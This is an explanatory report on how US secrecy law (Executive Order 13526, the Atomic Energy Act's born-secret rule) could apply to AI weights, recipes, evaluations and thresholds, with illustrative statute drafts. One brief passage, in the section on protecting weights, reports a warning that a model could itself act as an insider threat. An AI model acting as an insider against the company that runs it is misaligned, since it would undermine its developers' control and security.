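# Defining which AI information would be classifiable: weights, recipes, evaluations and thresholds

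## What a secrecy rule has to define, and the AI information it could cover

Information is classified when a government formally marks it as secret because disclosing it would damage national security. People may see it only if the government has cleared them and they need it for their work. Those who pass it on can lose their access and their jobs, and sometimes go to prison. The United States has long classified war plans, intelligence sources and the design of nuclear weapons.

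Whether some knowledge about artificial intelligence belongs in the same system is now an open question. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of the leading AI companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. One response would be better physical and computer security. Classification would be a stricter one, since it restricts people as well as protecting facilities, and a government that chose it would first have to define which information it covered. "AI" is too vague a category because a trained model, the method that produced it and its score on a test of hacking skill are separate things. Different people hold them, and some are much easier to hide than others.

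### Classification under Executive Order 13526

Most US classification rests on presidential orders. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that has long tracked government secrecy, notes that statute protects only a minority of classified information, such as nuclear weapons design. For the rest, the governing text is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed that December. Under it, an official may classify something only if all four of these conditions hold:

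1. The person deciding is an "original classification authority", an official who has written authorization to classify information in the first instance.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information falls into at least one of eight subject categories.
4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe that damage.

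The eight categories are military plans, weapons and operations; information from foreign governments; intelligence activities and cryptology; foreign relations; scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security; programs for safeguarding nuclear materials; the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure; and weapons of mass destruction. AI is not listed, but a drafter would hardly need to add it. A new training method could count as a scientific or technological matter. A finding that a model can break into a power grid's control systems concerns the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and a finding that it can help someone culture a pathogen concerns weapons of mass destruction. The subject list therefore excludes rather little AI information, and whether such information can be classified depends mostly on the other conditions.

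The order defines damage as harm to the national defense or foreign relations of the United States. A company's lost revenue does not count on its own, and the order forbids officials to classify anything in order to restrain competition, prevent embarrassment or conceal a violation of law. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could cause damage, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage, but the order contains no scale for telling these apart. Under the order, an official with significant doubt about the need to classify should not classify, and one with significant doubt about the level should choose the lower. Nobody can enforce that rule in court, because the same paragraph rules out any right to judicial review under it.

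The second condition is the hardest to meet for AI. A company that trains a model with its own money on computers it owns or rents holds information that the government does not own, did not produce and does not obviously control. Under the order, no official can classify that company's model, however dangerous it is. But government contractors, licensees and grantees who create something they believe needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which then has 30 days to decide. A test report that government staff write about a private model also meets the condition, because the government produced it. The order defines many terms but not "control", so some cases are uncertain. For example, it is open to argument whether an agreement to let an agency test a model would bring any of the company's own files under government control.

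Nuclear weapons data does not have this problem because a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, covers it as Restricted Data, a category the order does not affect. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter in a history of US secrecy, the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor were the only US statutes that had set up a program to restrict the spread of information when the chapter was written.

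Officials also may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Much AI research consists of general mathematics and experiments, so its protection from classification would depend largely on how "clearly" is interpreted. However, an official may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional connection that itself meets the tests for classification. For example, if a defense contractor read forty published papers and listed which six techniques work well together at large scale, the list could be classified even though anyone can read the papers.

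The order also distinguishes original from derivative classification. Original classification is the initial determination that information needs protection. Derivative classification is restating, summarizing or reusing information that is already classified, and the person doing it needs regular training but not original classification authority. If an authorized official at the National Security Agency decides that the pass mark on a hacking test is Secret, that is original classification. An analyst who later puts the pass mark in a briefing and marks the page Secret is classifying derivatively. So is an engineer who takes the marking from a classification guide, the document in which an agency lists topics with the level and duration of secrecy for each.

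This distinction would matter a great deal in an AI company, because training runs constantly generate new files and measurements, and no small group of officials could rule on each of them. Nearly all the marking would be derivative, with company engineers applying a guide. If a line in that guide were carelessly written, engineers would mismark thousands of files before anyone with the authority to change it noticed.

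How much these tests restrain officials in practice is disputed. The Federation of American Scientists argues that classified information is, in practice, whatever the executive branch calls classified. It cites two cases. The Central Intelligence Agency declassified the total intelligence budget for 1997, $26.6 billion, but the figures from three to five decades earlier were still secret when the Federation wrote. A 2006 military manual that explained in nearly 200 pages how to use a weapon of known interest to terrorists was not classified. Two cases prove little about the whole system, but they suggest that a drafter should not count on the general tests to produce sensible results for AI, and that much depends on how specific the guidance underneath them is.

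### The information that one model produces

Suppose a company is building a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its staff first gather web pages, books, computer code and often text that other models have written. They then remove what they judge to be poor or duplicated and decide how much of each source to use. These choices make up the **data mixture**, the selection of training data and the proportions of its sources. A rival could have all the same web pages without knowing the mixture, for example that the company discarded nine tenths of the forum posts and trained the model on its mathematics texts three times.

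The staff also choose an **architecture**, which specifies the network's layers, their sizes and how they connect. A competent engineer can often write one down in a few pages of code.

The **training recipe** consists of the methods, settings and order of steps that the company uses to train the model. It covers how much to adjust the model after each batch of examples, when to shrink those adjustments, when to introduce harder material, and how to teach the finished text-predictor to follow instructions or to work through long problems by trial and reward. Much of a recipe is a record of methods that failed. RAND, a US research organization, uses the broader term "algorithmic insight" for any technique or design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The term covers architectures and recipes, but not raw data or the trained model.

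The training run then produces the **weights**, which are the numbers that the model learns. They start out more or less random, and the training software adjusts them repeatedly over weeks or months. Because machines fail and runs go wrong, the company saves copies along the way, called checkpoints. A run therefore leaves a series of intermediate weights as well as the final weights from the last stage of training. A late checkpoint is already a working model, though usually somewhat weaker than the final one. Weights matter for security in a way that nothing earlier in the process does, because anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without having the data or knowing the recipe.

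Before release, the company and perhaps a government agency test the model. Some of these tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether the model can help with serious harm such as cyberattacks or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The **evaluation results** can include both a single percentage and a transcript in which the model works out, step by step, how to break into a particular piece of software, and readers could use these in very different ways.

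Finally, the company puts the model to use, and the model produces **outputs**, which are the text, code or images that users receive. If the company sells access through a website, outputs are the only item on this list that customers directly see. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is an open-weight model, and any later decision to keep those weights secret comes too late. Another developer can also train a new model on a large collection of outputs to give it some of the original's abilities, a practice known as distillation.

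### Damage, secrecy and cost

Before writing any of these items into a rule, a drafter has to find out what damage disclosing it would do, whether it can be kept secret, and what drawbacks secrecy would have. Quist's account of early atomic research includes an example of each.

A measurement made in 1940 illustrates the damage that publication could have done. Physicists in the United States worked out how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and voluntarily withheld their report from publication. Their result indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and concluded that graphite would not work. They turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough for their key experiments. Quist writes that the German program might have looked significantly different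 if its scientists had learned of the American figure.

The withheld fact was one number in a technical report, and publishing it would have helped Germany only because Germany's own measurements were wrong. Damage therefore depends on how much more a rival could do with the information than without it. A drafter who cannot say which rival lacks which information has not yet met the order's requirement of identifiable damage. For AI, RAND warns that theft of algorithmic insights could save an adversary years of progress. That is the right kind of claim, but it is a general estimate, and an official would still have to show that it holds for a particular insight and adversary.

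Whether information can stay secret depends on several independent factors, including its size, how many people know it, and whether they are willing to cooperate. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, makes a two-terabyte file. That would fit on a portable drive, but a company might notice it leaving its network. A useful trick in a recipe may fit into a sentence, and the engineer who thought of it takes it along to the next job. Secrecy can also fail when only some of the people who know cooperate. The Princeton physicist L. A. Turner withheld a paper on how to make plutonium, but shortly afterwards *Physical Review* published a Berkeley group's report on a neighboring element, which contained a clue to the same idea. Some British scientists were annoyed enough that an official protest went through their embassy.

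Outsiders can also learn from what they observe, including what stops being published. A Soviet physicist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus US journals carried in 1940 and 1941, and correctly inferred that the Americans had made the subject secret. If AI companies suddenly stopped publishing on one narrow topic, that would be just as easy to spot. Outsiders can learn more from a model on public sale, because anyone can question it, time its answers and compare it with its competitors.

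The last factor is independent discovery. German physicists tried to find the graphite figure without American help, and only their own error kept them from getting it. AI rivals are close enough to make this a practical concern. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, evaluators at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and in July judged another comparable to a US model released about six months earlier. These gaps are an imperfect measure of independent discovery, because some of the catching up may come from published research, distillation or theft. But they are short compared with the classification periods in Executive Order 13526, where the default is ten years if the official cannot name an earlier date or event for declassification.

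The harm done by secrecy is easy to underrate because it takes the form of work that doesn't happen. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the US government's committee on uranium, did not circulate an early draft of a 1941 British report on the feasibility of an atomic bomb. His colleague Gregory Breit was similarly secretive about research on fast neutrons. Quist judges that their secrecy probably delayed the American bomb effort, the program it was meant to protect, for a significant time. The secretary of the wartime research council that adopted strict compartments (each person learned only what their own task required) later wrote that the practice had probably gone too far and that more exchange would have saved time and manpower. But he also thought it had made the armed services more willing to trust civilian scientists with secrets.

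Besides slowing science, secrecy about AI hinders safety research, which depends on outsiders who can check a developer's or an agency's findings. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026) that the small Commerce Department center that tests AI models had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun to ask why. The article does not attribute the halt to classification, but outsiders would have the same difficulty checking the center's work whatever the reason.

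Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* gives both sides of the argument over secret government testing. Regulators do not approve medicines by secret methods or run secret crash tests on cars, and the public has little reason to trust the verdicts of a hidden process. The column still mostly sides with the government, because the tests are meant less to certify a model as safe than to give the government a head start on what is coming, and a state would want to keep a head start in offensive hacking private anyway. That defense works for the detailed findings about cyberattacks, but it is much weaker for the rest of the process, such as which models must be tested.

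Secrecy also burdens companies. Those with classified work need cleared staff and separate buildings and networks, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, whom the government does not ordinarily clear. The burden would depend on what is classified. Classifying an evaluation transcript would inconvenience a handful of testers, while classifying an architecture would affect almost everyone who works on the model.

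### The law in December 2026

A search of news coverage and official summaries found no statute or order that creates an AI-specific category of classified information. The search did not cover news from November and December or the annual defense and intelligence authorization acts, where Congress could place such a provision, so it could have missed one.

The fullest official summary is the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (9 July 2026). It covers two documents that President Trump signed in June. Executive Order 14409 asks companies to let the government examine powerful models before release, and a national security memorandum directs defense and intelligence officials to help industry secure its data centers and AI technologies. The summary mentions no new class of secrets in either document, but it notes that companies that volunteer may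 face probing questions about architecture, training data and test results. Some of the private information described above may therefore end up in government files, where it is easier to argue that the information meets the condition on ownership or control.

Some AI information is already classified under the ordinary rules. The June order provides for a classified benchmarking process and a threshold based on it, and *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the government was keeping both the benchmarks and the thresholds classified. These are the government's own tests, so they meet the ownership condition. The framework around them is not classified, but the White House has not published it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) found it still unpublished in September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,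 2026) found the same on 13 October, when it was also unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. An agency can evidently withhold a document from the public without classifying it, and such a document has no classification markings, no stated level and no date on which the secrecy ends.

In 2026 the government used export control, the law on what may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals, to restrict two AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, requiring a license before any foreign person, including a foreign employee inside the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and it switched the models off for everyone.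 A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos. According to the National Law Review, Fable came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, and the letters never appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette.

The episode shows how damaging a blunt restriction can be, but the restriction was an export control, not classification. Export controls limit who may receive something but don't otherwise change its legal status. An American engineer with access to Mythos needed no security clearance, and nobody had to assign a classification level to the weights.

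Other measures place duties on companies. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes an Illinois law, signed on 6 July, that from 1 January 2027 requires developers of large frontier models to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access. Publishing a classified file is an offense, but a developer that published its own weights would be giving away its own property. Six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), says it covers safety policies, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations.

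Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates relating to auditors and board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which does not mention classification. A federal task force that the president announced on 4 October is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027.

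## Choosing the form of the rule: born secret, a list of items, or case by case

A secrecy law can define its subject in three ways. The first is to make all information in a field secret from the moment anyone creates it until an official releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". The second is to cover only the items the law names. The third is to let an official decide case by case, as Executive Order 13526 does.

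The choice matters most for information that no official has reviewed. Under a born-secret rule, an unreviewed idea is already secret, and the person who had it risks breaking the law by describing it to a colleague. A list settles in advance whether the idea is secret, provided that the drafter foresaw it. Under a case-by-case rule, people can share the idea freely until an official learns of it and classifies it, and by then it may already be on the internet.

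### Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act

The United States has used a born-secret rule only for nuclear energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies that name to all data "concerning" any of three activities:

1. designing, making or using atomic weapons;
2. producing special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
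3. using that material to produce energy.

The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. It applies regardless of who owns the data or whether disclosure would cause damage, and it does not exempt facts that are already in textbooks. The word "concerning" makes it even broader, because a measurement of how a metal corrodes could concern the production of plutonium if the metal lines a reactor.

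Congress wrote the first version in 1946 and revised it in 1954. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* compares the two texts, and the differences are small. The 1946 definition covered the manufacture and use of weapons, and the 1954 Act added their design. It also replaced "power" with "energy" and "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", the latter mainly to bring in fusion fuels such as tritium. The test for release changed more. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge, could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defense and security. The 1954 Act changed the test to whether publication posed an "undue risk", which left more room for judgment. Companies wanted to build power reactors and needed the information to do so. By April 1955 the Commission had a permit program that gave businesses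 access to Restricted Data for civilian purposes.

Congress first considered restricting less than a whole field. Senator McMahon's draft of December 1945 would have left basic scientific information free and restricted only technical information. The draft treated a result as basic science and the technique for achieving it as technical information. One witness told the Senate committee that in his experience the two overlapped and would be very difficult to separate. Congress abandoned the distinction. Its members worried about Soviet spying, doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough, and thought that atomic weapons, power and science were largely inseparable.

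Someone drafting a rule for AI would have the same problem, but worse. If a researcher finds that a model learns faster when engineers reduce the size of its adjustments in a certain pattern, that finding is both a scientific result about learning and the complete instruction for getting the benefit.

In practice, the nuclear rule no longer works purely by definition. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, new information becomes Restricted Data only if it fits the definition and its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. The Energy Department's Director of Classification decides this by weighing seven criteria, including whether the information would help an adversary or a terrorist, whether publication would benefit public discussion and economic growth, and whether the facts are so widely known that classifying them would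 damage the classification system's credibility. The Director starts from a list of six areas presumed secret, such as detailed weapon designs, and a list of fourteen presumed open. If the Director has significant doubt about classifying the information, it stays unclassified. When the department last rewrote these rules, in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), it made clear that everyone below the Director who marks documents as Restricted Data is classifying derivatively.

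A list and an official's decision now supplement the born-secret statute. Quist doubted that this was lawful when an earlier version of the rules appeared in 1998. He reasoned that if Congress has already made the information secret, an official has no discretion to find that it was never secret.

Research on new methods of separating isotopes (the step that enriches uranium) is an exception to the born-secret rule in the nuclear field. Scientists may do this research openly until it shows a "reasonable potential" to separate practical quantities of special nuclear material, at which point restrictions apply. Quist calls this information classified at adolescence. The exception does not cover two established methods, gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge.

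### Secrets that private people create

The executive order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act also covers information outside those limits, so a physicist working alone can create Restricted Data. As Quist points out, the Act does not forbid creating the data, but it does forbid passing it to anyone without authorization. The physicist could also lose the right to possess the work for lack of a security clearance.

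The documented case is SILEX, a process for separating isotopes with lasers. On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about it was Restricted Data. This was the first use of a 1998 regulation that requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to make such decisions personally and in writing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the department must also announce the decision in the Federal Register, though it need not give details. These safeguards make the treatment of private data look much more like a case-by-case rule than the Act's text suggests. But until the Secretary signs a decision, a private inventor's work may already be secret under the Act even though nobody has made the determination the regulation requires.

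Earlier officials mostly relied on requests. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, and all four complied. They had been working under government access permits, so the Commission knew who they were and had some leverage over them. It would be much harder to find, let alone persuade, everyone who might think of an improvement to neural networks.

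### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 a publisher refused such a request. Howard Morland, a writer with no access to classified documents, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop publication. On 9 March, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily barred the magazine from disclosing any Restricted Data in the article and set a hearing for a week later (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979).

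Morland said that all his sources were unclassified, but on the government's theory that was no defense. *‘Born Classified’* (Goodale, 1979), a column written while the case was before the judge, explained that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information, leaked it or taken it from a government office. The information only had to meet the statutory definition, and the publisher had to have the knowledge that the statute required. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government conceded that the underlying science was public but claimed that the danger came from explaining concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

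The judge granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. According to the account from Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU), he reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its right to free speech, but wrongly ruling against the government might help bring about thermonuclear war. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details.

The injunction ended when the government dropped the suit, after another publication had printed essentially the same information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) is only a dismissal, dated 1 October, so no appeals court ever ruled on whether an idea can be born secret. According to Quist, this was the only time the government had gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply.

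A definition like the Act's can reach an idea that someone assembles entirely from public sources, and in this case a trial judge was willing to enforce it. But if one person can assemble the idea, others can too, and a court order against the first person doesn't stop them. John Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, had already designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. He described himself as a below-average physics student and said that was the point. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his design too.

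The Act punishes people who disclose Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. This requirement ought to protect an innocent author, but Zhang and Henderson read the judge as more or less assuming the magazine's knowledge once the government had shown that the information could do harm. They apply the same reasoning to a company whose AI model puts nuclear secrets together in its output.

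The conjunction argument would be very hard to limit in AI research, because a large share of AI papers and much of the engineering inside AI companies combine known techniques in new ways. A judge who accepted the government's 1979 argument under an AI statute would have difficulty identifying a new paper that it didn't cover.

### Mark and Scher's case for the nuclear precedent

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) contains the fullest argument for following the nuclear example. It is a legal analysis by researchers at two organizations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They call research classification a sound policy but don't claim that it should be the government's priority. Their argument starts from the claim that no agency currently has the authority to classify private AI research. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress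 to do something this important, so an executive order would probably fail.

They argue that Congress could model such an authorization on the Atomic Energy Act, which already does what an AI statute would have to do. The Act covers academic and commercial work as well as government work. It sets out who may receive the data and punishes those who pass it on. It also provides a way to release findings once that is safe, and it has lasted since 1946. They think the government would not need to invent new enforcement procedures if Congress followed the Act. They compare AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

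This argument seems right about administration. The Act shows that Congress can make private technical knowledge secret and that an agency can run the system for decades, but it doesn't show that secrecy would have the same effect on AI. Mark and Scher mention that no country has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945 and that there are no widely publicized reports of terrorists or other non-state groups possessing one, but they say secrecy may have contributed only indirectly. Scarce materials would explain the absence of terrorist bombs even if every design had been public, and the Phillips and Morland episodes suggest that quite a lot of design knowledge was accessible.

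Mark and Scher have a similar reservation. The computational and physical barriers to developing AI are significantly lower than those to building a bomb, which takes materials that the public cannot easily get. They add that more efficient algorithms and better hardware may eventually let people develop advanced AI without huge data centers. A person can share AI research and start developing a model on the same home computer. They think monitoring compliance would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible without a robust classification scheme. They cite Jack Teixeira, the National Guardsman who pleaded guilty after Top Secret documents circulated in online chat rooms in 2023. Those were ordinary classified government papers, whereas an AI rule would also have to cover people outside government whose notes have no classification markings.

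Lower barriers make secrecy more valuable, because knowledge may be the main thing an adversary lacks, but they also make it less likely to work. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the relevant knowledge is already out, and in this respect AI in 2026 looks very different from nuclear energy in 1946. Quist explains that the wartime bomb project, and for many years the Atomic Energy Commission after it, produced nearly all US atomic information. The government controlled everything from uranium mining to the finished weapon and owned almost all the fissionable material. Born secrecy was a natural rule for information that originated in a secret program. AI is much closer to conventional military technology, most of which companies developed to sell. The government had to classify information about that technology by a deliberate act once the technology had a defense use.

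Some AI knowledge is unpublished, however. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that AI companies increasingly keep algorithmic insights secret for commercial reasons. They suggest that governments may need to restrict publication of the riskiest insights, and list the born-secret doctrine among several precedents that researchers should study. The objection that the information is already widely known does not apply to a method that only one laboratory knows. This supports secrecy for recent, unpublished work at a few companies, a far smaller target than the whole field.

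The nuclear definition also relies on special nuclear material, a short list of substances that an inspector can test for. AI has no physical equivalent, and developers use the same methods to train chatbots, weather models and systems that read medical scans. A drafter could tie a born-secret rule to the amount of computing used in training, which can be measured. But researchers usually test a method on small models before applying it to a large one, so the rule could miss the method when it is first developed.

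A born-secret rule for AI would also harm industry, because AI is already a commercial business. In 1946 there was no commercial nuclear power for secrecy to damage, and Congress loosened the rules within eight years, once companies began to want nuclear power.

### One sentence of statute for each form

The following sentences are illustrative. No legislature has proposed them, and each omits the penalties, definitions and procedures a statute would need.

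1. Born secret: "All data concerning the design, training or operation of large AI models is secret from its creation, whoever creates it, unless the Secretary has released it."
2. List: "The complete weights of any AI model trained with more than a stated number of operations, and any unpublished optimizer used to train such a model, are secret, whoever holds them."
3. Case by case: "The Secretary may classify information about AI, whoever holds it, by a written order that identifies the information and describes the damage that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause."

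Three examples show how differently the three forms of rule work. The first is a new university paper on attention, the mechanism a language model uses to determine which earlier words bear on the next one. The second is a laboratory's unreleased optimizer, the procedure that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its weights. The third is the weight file of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence.

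| Item | Born secret | List | Case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| University paper on attention | Secret from the first draft | Open | Open unless the Secretary acts before publication |
| Unreleased optimizer | Secret from the first note | Secret once the laboratory trains a large enough model with it | Open until the Secretary learns of it and signs an order |
| Frontier weight file | Secret throughout training | Secret once training passes the stated number | Secret from the date of the order |

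The main attraction of a born-secret rule is that it misses very little. It would cover an important discovery on the day someone made it, even if no official had anticipated it. But until the Secretary released them, it would also cover every existing textbook on language models and the weights that anyone can already download. A graduate student without a clearance who wrote the paper on attention would have no right to keep a copy.

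The Secretary could reduce the damage by releasing whole subjects at once. The nuclear rules do this with a presumption that basic science, including mathematics and engineering, is unclassified. An AI agency that copied this presumption would release most of what the statute made secret, because most AI methods are mathematics or engineering.

A rule modeled on isotope separation would be less drastic. Researchers could work openly on a new optimizer until it showed a reasonable potential to improve a frontier model. But the researchers would be the first to see this potential, and they would have a strong incentive to publish before checking for it carefully.

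The list affects far fewer people. Its entry on weights is easier to apply than its entry on the optimizer, because a weight file is an identifiable object. An optimizer is an idea, and engineers can often get a similar benefit by changing something the statute doesn't call an optimizer. The list also omits architectures and data mixtures, so a laboratory could publish the most valuable part of its recipe without breaking the law. And because the statute is public, rivals can learn from it which kinds of knowledge the government considers worth protecting.

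Lists can also be too broad. Mark and Scher discuss the US Munitions List, an export-control list that once included cryptographic software able to keep information confidential. That description covered an encryption algorithm that Daniel Bernstein had developed as an academic project, and he sued over the license he needed to publish it. The illustrative entry on optimizers is also too broad, because it covers useless unpublished optimizers as well as brilliant ones.

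A test of harm would help with that. Congress wrote one for a list of nuclear information in 1980, when it gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, power to protect details of how license holders guard their plants and materials. These details are unclassified and mostly do not belong to the government. According to Quist, the bill first covered details whose disclosure "could have" a significant adverse effect. A committee of both chambers objected that the agency could then withhold information without showing any probability of harm. It also rejected "is likely to", which would have required better than even odds, and settled on "could reasonably be expected to have". The same phrase in the AI list would exclude the useless optimizer, but somebody would first have to judge that it was useless.

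Narrow entries also have a constitutional advantage. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing research as presumptively unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The government can show such a threat more easily for one weight file than for everything concerning AI.

The case-by-case sentence covers the least information, since nothing becomes secret until an official has described the damage. Unlike the executive order, it would reach private information. A 1917 statute set a precedent for this by letting the Commissioner of Patents make certain privately developed patents secret. Inventors sent their inventions to patent officials, but AI laboratories have no comparable reason to send the government an optimizer they would rather keep to themselves, and the Secretary cannot classify something without knowing that it exists.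 The university paper presents a different problem, because it could be public the day it is finished.

Congress could require laboratories to report new methods and keep them confidential for a short period while the Secretary decides whether to classify them. The executive order already imposes a similar duty on contractors and gives the agency 30 days to answer. But a laboratory makes many small discoveries every week, and a duty to report all of them would overwhelm the agency, so the statute would still need a list of which ones to report.

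## Model weights: which files and which copies

Weights are the easiest AI information to define because they exist as a file, and a company knows when it has made one. A training recipe is harder to define because part of it may exist only in people's heads. Weights are also expensive to produce and immediately useful to a thief, so an official can describe the damage their theft would cause.

A company keeps several versions of a model's weights, including checkpoints, backups, compressed copies for cheaper servers and versions trained for particular jobs. The illustrative list entry on the "complete weights" of large models omits many of these and, read literally, would also omit a stolen copy with one number missing.

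### RAND's case for protecting weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, explains that weights are the critical asset because they combine the results of everything that goes into a model, including the computing, the data and the improvements in method. Reproducing them independently requires all the same inputs. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

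Besides the weights, a thief needs only the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that this computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of words that language models process). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are old, but the argument holds as long as running a model costs far less than training it.

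RAND also thought weights were more practical to protect than the alternatives. Many engineers need to know the architecture, and one of them could leak it from memory. Few people need to read the whole weight file, so a company can put it behind an interface that lets staff use the model without copying the weights. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the company doesn't fully control it.

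The size of the file also helps protect it from theft. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (another word for weights) takes up 2.1 terabytes at 2 bytes each, but only about 0.5 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits (half a byte) each. If a company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the uncompressed file takes about 19 days to send out and the compressed one about five, which gives the company some time to notice.

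Later work has looked at threats beyond the theft of weights. RAND defined five security levels, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a group of AI companies, data center operators and security specialists, is working out how to reach that level. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the aim is for US laboratories to be able to activate it within three to six months of choosing to. The institute thinks the laboratories probably won't reach it on the current path before AI systems automate much of AI research.

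The group's co-leader, Thiergart (2025), said in her talk *Security* that some companies still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She said algorithmic secrets are much harder to protect, because they can be a couple of lines of code. She also warned that rivals might sabotage a model, and that the model itself could act as an insider threat. Classification would help only indirectly with these last two dangers, because it controls who may see information but does not stop someone with access from changing it.

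Thiergart doubts that the usual government secrecy procedures would suit the AI industry. She considers US clearances too slow and thinks strict compartments would reduce productivity too much. She wants new forms of vetting that would let the industry's many foreign staff keep working. Her proposals would therefore protect weights against foreign states without many of the personnel rules that normally come with classification.

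### Files, descendants and capabilities

A drafter can identify secret weights by file, by descent or by capability. A file rule identifies one file, for example by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. A descent rule also covers anything computed from the secret weights. A capability rule covers any weights that can perform a specified task, whatever their origin.

A file rule, which identifies a file by its hash, is precise but nearly useless by itself. Changing one of the 1.05 trillion numbers changes the hash, so the rule doesn't cover any item in this table.

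| Item | Descent from the final weights | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Missed | Covered if it passes the test |
| Optimizer state | Doubtful | Missed, because it cannot run |
| Part of the file | Covered, however small | Missed unless the part can run |
| Compressed copy | Covered | Covered if it still passes |
| Fine-tuned version | Covered, however harmless | Covered if it passes |
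| Small add-on | Covered if trained on the secret model | Missed by itself |
| Merged model | Covered, however small the secret share | Covered if it passes |
| Distilled student | Missed unless descent includes outputs | Covered if it passes |

A rule that covers the final model and its descendants misses earlier checkpoints, because those were saved before the final model existed. A drafter can fix this by covering all the weights a training run produces after a stated point. Without such a point, the rule would include the first checkpoint, which is close to random numbers. A capability test could separate useful checkpoints from useless ones, but a company may save hundreds and would have to test each one. Some checkpoints may be more dangerous than the finished product. One saved just before safety training has most of the model's abilities but has not yet been trained to refuse harmful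 requests.

Optimizer states are the records that training software uses to decide how to adjust each weight. A common type of optimizer keeps two averages per weight, one of recent adjustment signals and one of their squares. At four bytes each, these take up 8.4 terabytes for the example model, four times as much as the weights. Disclosing the averages alone would do little damage because nobody can run a model from them. They help someone who has the weights resume training smoothly, but that person could also start new averages from zero. However, training software often saves them in the same file as a precise copy of the weights, so the rule has to depend on what the file contains, not on what engineers call it.

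Partial copies are harder to classify. Suppose the company splits its 2.1 terabytes into 60 files of 35 gigabytes. A thief with one file couldn't run the model, but a thief with 59 could perhaps train replacements for the missing numbers at a small fraction of the original cost. Only experiments could show how many files in between would be dangerous. A capability rule may miss the 59 files because they don't run as they are. A descent rule covers too much, since an engineer who prints ten weights in a chart would be disclosing a secret. The law could exempt small extracts, provided that it adds up everything one person takes.

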